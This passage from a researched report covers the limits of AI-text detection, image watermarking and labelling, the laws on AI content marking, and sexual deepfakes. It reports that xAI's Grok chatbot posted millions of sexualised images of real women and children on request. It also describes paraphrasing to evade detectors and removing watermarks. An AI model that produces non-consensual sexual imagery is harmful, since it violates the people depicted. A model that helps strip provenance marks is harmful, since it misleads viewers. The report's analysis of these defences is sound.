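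Puccetti suggests a central service that would send a text to every participating company's detector. A teacher would not have to ask each company separately, but false positives would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000, and their errors were independent, the service would wrongly flag about one in 100. The service would also miss text from any open-weight model whose user had removed the watermark.

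### A limit on every detector

Detectors that rely on style alone might remain unreliable even with better engineering. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on detection that depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing. They measure this difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the machine does. TV ranges from 0, when people and the machine write every text equally often, to 1, when they never write the same text.

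For example, suppose there are only two possible replies to a message, "thanks" and "thank you". People choose "thanks" 60% of the time and the machine chooses it 40% of the time. Their probabilities differ by 0.2 for each reply, so TV is (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 0.2. A detector that treats every "thank you" as machine-written catches 60% of the machine's replies and wrongly flags 40% of people's. Its recall is 0.2 higher than its false-positive rate, which equals the TV.

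No detector can do better than this. At any threshold, recall is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. The AUROC (the measure called AUC in studies of video detectors) is the area under a graph of recall against the false-positive rate. Adding up the highest possible recall across all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A teacher who accepted a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 21% of machine-written essays. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

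The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic forecast for detection also assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to human text in small artificial languages and in simplified versions of GPT-2's output. But GPT-2 was trained only to imitate web pages. Developers train modern chatbots further to be helpful, which may give them a recognisable style, and Anthropic itself mentions that AI models often use certain phrases. Models that write better therefore don't necessarily write more like a typical person. Watermarks avoid the limit by deliberately increasing TV.

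### The reply from longer samples

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but object that it covers only a single sample. People investigating a suspicious social media account can read hundreds of its posts. Small differences add up, so the total variation distance between large collections of human and machine text approaches 1 even when the distance between single texts is small.

The example of the two replies shows how. One reply identifies the writer correctly 60% of the time. With 25 independent replies from the same writer, a detector that goes by the majority is right 85% of the time, and with 101 replies it is right 98% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a target AUROC of A grows in proportion to

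(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)).

Halving the TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. If TV is exactly 0, no number is enough.

In one set of experiments, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as passages grew longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. In another test, a simple detector improved from 73% to 97% when given two texts instead of one. If its scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, a second independent text would raise 73% to only about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

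Whether a detector has enough text to work in practice depends on who is checking. A social network can collect many posts from one account, though a spammer can open a new account after every few messages. A teacher usually has a single essay, and because its sentences are related to one another, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples. Adding the student's earlier essays may not help, because the student may have written those without a machine.

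### The same limit for pictures and voices

The limit holds for any two sources, so it also applies to pictures, video and speech. If a generator's clips became statistically identical to genuine footage, no program could tell them apart from the content alone, though signed photographs could still be verified by their signatures.

Video gives a detector more data than text does. Even a short clip contains millions of pixels, so tiny differences can add up within it. This may explain how some detectors recognised the LTX clips that fooled human viewers. But neighbouring frames are very similar, so a second of video provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

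Compression makes the problem worse. When a website processes genuine and fake videos in the same way, the total variation distance between their distributions cannot increase. Telephone calls are difficult for the same reason, and a short call from a stranger also provides few samples.

### The four dates

For people who pass off machine-written text as their own, the dates are:

| Date | Event | When |
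|---|---|---|
| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | February 2019 |
| Offence in public hands (O₂) | ChatGPT opens to the public | November 2022 |
| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | Grover and OpenAI's first GPT-2 detector | May 2019 |
| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | Turnitin's detector reaches universities | April 2023 |

The research lag is three months and the deployment lag is five (3 + 47 − 45 = 5). Statistical detectors of fake text go back to at least 2008, and text watermarks to 2001, but neither was designed for text like GPT-2's. The deployment lag is short because Turnitin could add a detector to software that its university customers already used.

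The choice of ChatGPT for O₂ is debatable, because anyone could try the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a website in May 2019 and download the full model for free that November. Counted from November 2019, the deployment lag is 41 months. Most of the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT came from the need for better models, since OpenAI's staged release accounted for at most nine months.

More than seven years after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, detection of machine-written text is still not in ordinary use among people reading news, reviews or messages. Universities run millions of essays through detectors, which can wrongly flag honest students' work, but most readers have no such check on the misleading news and spam that OpenAI originally feared.

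## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated images and video

A company that runs an image generator can mark every picture before anyone else sees it. It can add a visible logo, put a note such as a Content Credential in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the pixels), or hide a watermark in the pixels. It can also delay the generator's release until the mark is ready. If the defence can come first anywhere in synthetic media, it should be able to here.

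### How an invisible watermark works

Engineers have hidden messages in digital pictures since the 1990s, and by 2017 researchers were training neural networks for the task. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's system, which uses two networks. An encoder f changes a picture x very slightly, so that f(x) looks the same but carries a mark. A decoder g examines a picture and answers +1 if it finds the mark and −1 if it doesn't. Engineers train the two networks together:

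1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. A program edits the marked picture and an unmarked one in some everyday way, τ, such as resizing or compressing them.
3. The decoder guesses which of them has the mark.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the visible change to the picture below a limit, ε.

In symbols, the training minimises the average of

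ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and d measures how different two pictures look. Because the edits are part of the training, the networks settle on marks that usually survive them. A higher ε allows a sturdier mark that people are more likely to notice.

A watermark can also carry a message, such as a code for the generator or the customer. In *The Stable Signature*, by Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), a decoder reads a 48-bit message from a picture and counts how many bits match the expected code. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by chance. If the decoder requires 41 matches, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3 million, or roughly 300 a day on a website that receives a billion a day. Fernandez and colleagues compare this with the best detector they knew of that relied on a generator's accidental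 traces. That detector would have wrongly flagged 10 million pictures a day and missed half the fakes.

The calculation assumes that the bits read from pictures without a watermark behave like coin tosses. Fernandez and colleagues adjusted their decoder to make this roughly true. Gowal and colleagues distrust such calculations and measure false positives on large collections of pictures instead.

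Editing makes a watermark harder to detect. With the threshold set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues' system detected the watermark in 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their size. It detected the watermark in 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

Google tests whether its watermark is invisible by showing staff marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side. With a new version of the watermark, they should answer correctly 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Logos, black-and-white photographs and pictures with large areas of even colour are the hardest to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some kinds of picture unmarked makes it easier to mark the rest well, but nobody can then use the watermark to check the ones left out.

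Google's encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, so the same watermark can serve all its generators, and engineers can easily update it or turn it off. But when a company gives away a generator that is watermarked this way, users can turn the watermark off too.

### What each release included

| Generator | Mark at release | Who could check for it |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI, 2022) | Visible logo | Anyone, by eye |
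| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, August 2022) | Invisible watermark in the accompanying program | Anyone with the free decoder |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI, September 2023) | No Content Credentials until early 2024 | Anyone, if the record survived |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI, September 2025) | Visible watermark and Content Credentials | Anyone, if the marks survived |

DALL·E 2 ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could mark every picture. It put a small logo in the lower right corner. A user mentions the logo in *Detecting Dall-E generated images*, a post on OpenAI's forum asking whether there was also a hidden mark. OpenAI presented the first DALL·E in January 2021, but it began seriously discussing how to make its pictures traceable only in early 2023, according to its own account in Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024).

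Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI published on 22 August 2022, was the first image generator of this quality that people could download and run themselves. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that a crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing". Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a user-adjustable filter for unwanted pictures and a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use. It does not mention a watermark, but the sample program that came with the model added an invisible one, according to the instructions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

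The watermark arrived on the same day as the model, but it achieved very little. The sample program added it after the model had finished a picture, so users could easily switch it off, as Fernandez and colleagues point out. Most people never had to switch it off, because other developers wrote their own programs around the model and many left the watermark out.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, made at least two pictures with each of 50 popular image generators, including a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then looked for marks in the files and read the companies' documentation. Three of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion that visitors could try on Hugging Face, and none of the three left a detectable mark.

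The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 generators, or 38%. This slightly overstates how common marking was, since five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Marks appeared in 8 of the 10 generators from companies that ran their own models, compared with 11 of the other 40. Only four generators automatically put a visible label on the fake photograph.

Fernandez and colleagues, who work at Meta and the French research institute Inria, proposed a remedy for open models. They retrain the last part of the generator, which turns its internal numbers into a picture, so that every picture comes out already marked. This takes about a minute on one chip and leaves no separate watermarking step to switch off. But anyone who has the weights can still alter them, and the retraining has to happen before a model is released, so it doesn't affect copies that people downloaded in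 2022.

### Google and OpenAI add marks

Google introduced SynthID on 29 August 2023, a year after Stable Diffusion was released. According to *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023), it began as a trial for a limited number of cloud customers using Google's Imagen generator. The checking program could report the watermark as found, possibly found or not found. By October 2025 Google was marking all its AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, but Gowal and colleagues wrote that the checking service was open only to trusted testers. Google opened it to everyone through Gemini, Chrome and its search engine between late 2025 and 2026, according to the European Broadcasting Union (2026), so most people waited over two years for a way to read the mark.

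OpenAI at first rejected both metadata and watermarks as too easy to evade. It worried that policymakers and the public would trust a weak method too much, and instead built a detector for pictures from DALL·E 3. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that the detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3's pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures that weren't AI-generated. But the detector also attributed 5% to 10% of other generators' pictures to DALL·E 3, and only selected researchers could use it.

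Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun attaching Content Credentials to DALL·E 3's images after all. Tech Monitor reported that the company warned the credentials were no "silver bullet", because most social media platforms removed metadata from uploads.

Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, came closest to launching with the defence already in place. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on release day, OpenAI promised a visible watermark and Content Credentials on every video. The company also kept internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora. Services for removing the visible mark spread almost immediately, as 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported.

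OpenAI may have promised too much about marking Sora videos. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, disputes that all the videos carried Content Credentials, and adds that only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could download videos without the visible mark. This was one user's test, but another version of OpenAI's statement, *Creating with Sora safely*, claims visible watermarks only for "many" videos. Sora has been unavailable since April 2026.

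In May 2026 OpenAI adopted SynthID, the watermark developed by its rival Google. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that new pictures from ChatGPT would carry both SynthID and Content Credentials, because a Content Credential holds more information and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also opened a website where anyone can check a picture for either mark. If the site finds neither, it gives no verdict, because someone may have removed them. The company extended the system to audio in July and to text in the EU in October.

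None of this shows ordinary viewers a notice. OpenAI's help pages tell users who want a visible mark to ask for one in the prompt (OpenAI). The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that the makers of many other generators have little reason to adopt such marks.

### Removal and forgery

People can remove invisible watermarks as well as visible ones. They can also forge watermarks, which would let someone discredit a genuine photograph of a crime by making it look AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues write that nobody has really solved the problem of training a watermark to withstand deliberate attack. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

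Watermarks may be enough for most purposes. Someone who shares a funny AI-generated picture has no reason to remove the watermark, so a website can label the picture correctly. A propagandist does have a reason, and if the removal works, the fake looks like any unmarked photograph. A watermark is therefore fairly good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but the lack of one is very poor evidence that a picture is real.

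A public watermark decoder, like a public detector, lets attackers test their attempts, so Gowal and colleagues list limits on how often anyone can use it among their precautions. Lawmakers, however, have begun to require public checking tools.

### From promises to laws

In July 2023 OpenAI and several other AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would give users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, including "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Each company could choose its method, and a mark that no website detects could arguably satisfy the wording. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a group of technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord also included work on watermarks and provenance records. Meta, LinkedIn and Google made public statements during 2024 about helping users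 recognise AI-generated content.

China was the first to make labeling mandatory. Since 1 September 2025, its rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, along with hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules also impose duties on the platforms that distribute the content.

California's AI Transparency Act and the marking rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act both took effect on 2 August 2026. The California law covers generators with at least a million monthly users and requires their makers to offer the public a tool for checking whether content came from those generators.

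Article 50 of the AI Act applies to companies of any size. It requires providers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Under a separate rule, anyone who uses an AI system to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues add, however, that private end users have no duties under the Act.

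The law deals with open models indirectly. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Article 50 covers finished systems, such as an app or a website, but not the model inside them. Stability AI could therefore publish a model that doesn't mark its images, while the maker of any app built on it would have to add a mark, even if the app was free and open-source. On paper, this fills the gap that Stable Diffusion exposed. But regulators must then find and check thousands of small developers instead of a few large ones, and many popular image apps come from outside the EU.

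The EU's AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

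Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published on 10 June. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes popular open models. Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but the law still applies to them.

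Most existing generators had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An amendment gave systems already on the EU market before 2 August another four months, while newer ones had to mark their output from the first day (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). An EU ban on systems that make intimate images without consent also took effect on 2 December.

Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can fully obey the marking rule while someone who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The criticism is slightly too broad, since deepfakes must also carry a visible disclosure. But it applies to the great majority of AI-generated pictures, which viewers can recognise only if the app that displays them checks for the mark.

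### Testing the labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether five platforms label AI-generated images and videos, as all five had promised to do. Over three weeks in 2025, its journalists published 516 posts containing such content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. When Indicator published the results in October, the companies that responded did not dispute them and described labelling as unfinished work.

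In March 2026 Indicator published a second test, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The conditions were also favourable, because the journalists used well-known generators and were not trying to hide anything.

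Most of the lost labels went missing because platforms didn't read the metadata in the form that generators wrote it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, has a metadata tag for AI-generated pictures. It found that Meta puts this tag directly in the file's ordinary metadata, while Google and OpenAI put it inside a Content Credential. Google and OpenAI also use different versions of the C2PA specification. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the tag in ordinary metadata, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read the tag in ordinary metadata and OpenAI's simpler Content Credentials, but not Google's. Each platform could read the marks of two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%.

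Instagram, which Meta owns, seemed to read only the ordinary tag. It recognised some pictures from Meta's generator but apparently could not recognise those from Google or OpenAI. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its generator did not seem to write Content Credentials and Instagram did not seem to read them. The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, thinks the platforms have the talent to fix this quickly and lack only the will. The results largely support him, because at least one platform could read each company's marks. The IPTC suggests that generators write the tag in both places and that platforms look in both.

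In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS ran the third test, on the checking tools that the new laws had called for. It covered thirteen companies whose generators had enough traffic to fall under the Californian law, including Google, OpenAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that correctly identified all the images from the company's own generator.

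Indicator describes the missing detectors as an apparent breach of current legal obligations. That seems right for California, where the duty applied immediately. It is less clear for the EU. Article 50 requires detectable marks but does not mention a public tool, only the code's signatories had agreed to build one, and older systems still had four months to comply.

According to the EBU, the detection tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each recognise only their own company's content, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try all four. In a Reuters test in July, Meta's tool, which relies on the company's own watermark, failed to recognise some of Meta's images after they were cropped. OpenAI's tool doesn't accept video.

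### The four dates

For realistic pictures that a program generates from a written description, the dates are:

| Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | OpenAI presents the first DALL·E | January 2021 |
| Offence in public hands (O₂) | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | August 2022 |
| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | Neural networks hide messages in pictures | 2017 |
| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | Large platforms label some AI-generated posts | By October 2025 |

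Measured from mid-2017, the research lag is about −42 months. The deployment lag is at most 38 months (−42 + 99 − 19 = 38) and could be up to 20 months shorter, because platforms began promising labels in February 2024 and Indicator's first test shows only that some labels were appearing by October 2025. Choosing the invisible watermarks of the 1990s for D₁ would lengthen the defence's research lead by about two decades without changing the deployment lag.

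Stable Diffusion's sample program watermarked its images from the first day, so one could also argue that the deployment lag was zero. But a watermark doesn't help viewers until the websites they use check for it, and by then developers using the model had dropped the watermark.

Whether an AI-generated picture gets a label depends on both the generator and the platform. If people used the 50 generators in the 2025 survey equally, and a platform labelled marked pictures at the rate LinkedIn did in March 2026, about a quarter of AI-generated pictures would get a label (0.38 × 0.67 = 0.25). On Instagram the share would be about 5%. The figures for ordinary pictures may be higher, because the largest companies mark their output and have the most users. For deliberate fakes they are probably lower, because a forger could have chosen any of the 31 generators in which the survey found no mark.

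## Sexual images made without consent

Sexual images made without consent were the first public use of deepfakes, but signatures, detectors, watermarks and labels all deal with deception. These tools do little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

### The Deeptrace count

The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name opened a forum for them on 2 November 2017, and Reddit closed it on 7 February 2018. The earliest website dedicated to deepfake pornography was registered that same month. In the summer of 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detectors, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019). Of these, 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were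 on mainstream pornography sites, together 96% of the total.

The 96% describes only the videos the team could find. On YouTube they mostly counted channels devoted to deepfakes, because searching for the word returned too many videos that merely discussed the subject. They therefore missed some harmless deepfakes, which makes the percentage too high. But they also missed all privately shared videos and did not count still pictures, so the number of sexual deepfakes was certainly higher than 14,056.

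Every person the team identified in the pornographic videos was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The 99% figure probably understates the harm to private individuals, because the team looked up each woman's profession in Wikidata, a public database that seldom includes people who aren't well known.

### DeepNude and its successors

In 2019 most face-swapping programs still required programming knowledge and a powerful computer. DeepNude, which went on sale on 23 June that year, required neither. It turned an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude. Four days later the news site Motherboard published a critical article, and so many people then tried to download the program that its website crashed within a day. Its makers wrote that "the world is not ready for DeepNude" and withdrew the program.

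Other people were soon distributing copies despite the withdrawal, and two new websites offered what they called improved versions. On 19 July the makers put the business up for sale for $30,000, and someone bought it anonymously.

By 2026 this had become a large market. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the online-harms research group ISD, found 181 websites offering such tools, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 that seemed to be accessible from Britain, only two checked that users were adults. Indicator had counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. A year later the ten most popular had over 38 million, according to a German think tank cited in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The two lists may differ, so the growth is hard to measure exactly.

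Some officials have pressured the companies that lead users to these tools. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Such pressure can affect only part of the traffic to websites. ISD found that more than half of the visitors to the ten largest sites went there directly, while search engines brought a quarter of the visits and social media and display advertising about 6%.

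### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

The largest known episode involved a mainstream company, Elon Musk's xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, has an account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began flooding the account with requests to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that it did so in nine days.

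The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a broader category and a slightly longer period. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised images of adults or children, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute. At that rate, Grok would produce as many sexualised images in 77 minutes as the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found online in 2019.

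With a sample this large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. Classifier mistakes and the definition of "sexualised" matter much more. The estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could shift it by about a fifth either way. Vergnolle (2026) treats this estimate as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writing of "at least" 23,000.

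X restricted the feature on 14 January, within about two weeks of the surge in requests, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to make such images. The company presumably could have imposed the same restrictions before releasing the feature.

### Harm without deception

Viewers could already tell that Grok's and DeepNude's pictures were synthetic, so even a perfect detector or label would not have given them new information. Grok's pictures appeared on the chatbot's own account, and DeepNude's carried a mark saying "fake", which was large in the free version and small in the paid one.

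Deception makes some of the harm worse. An employer may believe that a picture is real, or a blackmailer may threaten to convince the victim's family that it is. A reliable detector would help the victim prove that the picture is fake, but she would still have lost control over who sees her in a sexual image. Preventing or limiting that harm requires generators that block such requests, websites that remove the pictures, or laws that deter people from making and sharing them.

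A company that runs its own image generator can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to decline certain requests, block requests before they reach the model, and check each picture before the user sees it. These safeguards don't stop someone who uses a different generator. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual images made without consent, but the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the AI programs it audited on the site moderated their own output, The Next Web reported.

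### How hash matching works

Removing one copy of a picture achieves little if people upload it again elsewhere. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find further copies of known images of child sexual abuse. StopNCII, which a British charity launched with Meta's support in December 2021, applies the same idea to intimate images of adults, whether real or synthetic. It works as follows:

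1. A woman who fears that someone will share a picture of her selects it on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device reduces the picture to a fingerprint, a short string of digits that records its broad pattern of light and dark. The picture itself never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII adds the fingerprint to a list and shares the list with participating websites.
4. Each website computes the fingerprint of every picture it checks and compares it with those on the list.
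5. If two fingerprints are similar enough, the website blocks the picture or asks a moderator to look at it.

With PhotoDNA, child-protection organisations compile the list instead of the victims.

A fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, unlike the hash in a signed photograph. Suppose each fingerprint has 256 zeros and ones. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places on average, while those of a picture and its recompressed copy might differ in ten. A website that treats 30 or fewer differences as a match would catch the copy and almost never flag an unrelated picture.

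Hash matching can slow the spread of an image, but only once someone has put that image on the list. A victim may not know that a picture exists, or may not have a copy. Websites that specialise in such images also have no reason to take part. Nor can hash matching stop a generator from making new images. If a user runs the generator again on the same holiday photograph, the new fake can have a quite different fingerprint, so the victim must find and report it separately.

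### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires the images to be removed. It became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made knowingly publishing such images a federal crime, whether they are real or synthetic, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Almost every state already had some criminal law on deepfakes, but the rules varied from state to state.

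Platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer victims a way to request removal, and must take down the image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to FTC (2026) guidance. Hash matching can find more than identical copies, but under this rule a cropped copy may require a new request.

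Enforcement has mostly affected individuals and small websites. The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, and in June the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September a court sentenced the first person convicted under the Act, an Ohio man, to 15 years in prison. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, notes that he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a deepfake alone. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have fined any platform.

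The Act applies to publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour and keeps it private does not break this law.

### British law and the European ban

British law covers creation as well. Sharing a fake intimate image without consent became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024. In 2025 Parliament also made it a crime to create one, but the offence came into force only in early 2026, after the Grok episode. In September Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of such images. The government also planned to ban the apps themselves by the end of the year, according to The Next Web.

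The European Union has gone further by banning the generators. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited companies from offering AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or any material showing child sexual abuse. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to providers in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
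- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The second situation matters for general-purpose tools like Grok, whose makers can say they never intended this use. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

The ban would still not cover many pictures like those Grok generated. It applies to images that expose intimate parts of the body or show explicit sexual activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partial nudity that does neither. A picture that puts a real woman in a bikini against her will is therefore outside the ban, though other laws may apply.

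Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that for small firms the limit is the lower of the two. A website with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000. A fine of that size is a weak deterrent to the small operators who dominate this market, unless the authorities can also shut down their sites.

NewsIreland.EU reported that nine of the ten leading sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The one that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the operators had known the date since July. The Commission meanwhile asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools.

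### The objection to fast removal

Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the American 48-hour limit encourages censorship. A platform has little time to check whether a complaint is honest, and it has a financial reason to remove the post. If it thinks a complaint has only a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to $531 (0.01 × $53,088), far more than a single post is likely to earn. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the content no appeal procedure. A politician could therefore use a false complaint to suppress an embarrassing video, or a harasser could use one against an adult performer who posts her own pictures.

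Supporters of fast removal can reply that a platform can restore a lawful picture after a few days, but nobody can recall a fake nude that a whole school has saved. This is a good argument for acting quickly. A prompt appeal and a penalty for knowingly false complaints would meet much of the objection, because they would protect lawful posts without making victims wait.

Bans on generators can also restrict tools that have lawful uses. xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, and Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) sides with the company, arguing that the law is badly drafted. The EU's regulation addresses this concern by describing its ban as a justified and proportionate limit on free expression, because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent, and requires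 only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose providers. Because its wording is narrow, the ban does not cover bikini pictures.

### Why action came so late

It was clear from the first weeks who the victims were. Reddit closed the original deepfake forum after three months, and Deeptrace published its count of deepfake videos in 2019. Yet the American requirement to remove such images and the European ban did not come until 2026.

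Ajder and colleagues observed in 2019 that much of the media coverage concerned threats to democracy and cyberattacks on individuals and businesses, although almost all the videos they found were pornographic. Victims also had little power to protect themselves. A bank that fears cloned voices can buy a detector, but a woman whose face appears in a fake controls neither the generator nor the websites that show it, and she usually can't make their owners pay for the harm.

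The law was another obstacle, though people disagree about how serious. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, said there was a perceived "lacuna" (gap) in EU law (Euronews, 2026). Vergnolle argues that existing EU rules on the risks of large platforms should have helped prevent the Grok scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement. The European Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority all opened formal investigations into such images, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

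The speed of the European ban suggests that lawmakers' priorities explain the earlier delay better than legal difficulty does. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. By March 2026, two months after the Grok episode, both the Council and the Parliament had added a version of it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and it applied by December. Lawmakers took eight years to start, but once a scandal on a major platform had made the problem hard to ignore, they needed about a year.

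The digital-rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure, and that European companies can still export AI systems that are illegal at home.

### The four dates

For sexual deepfakes, with removal as the defence, the dates are:

| Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
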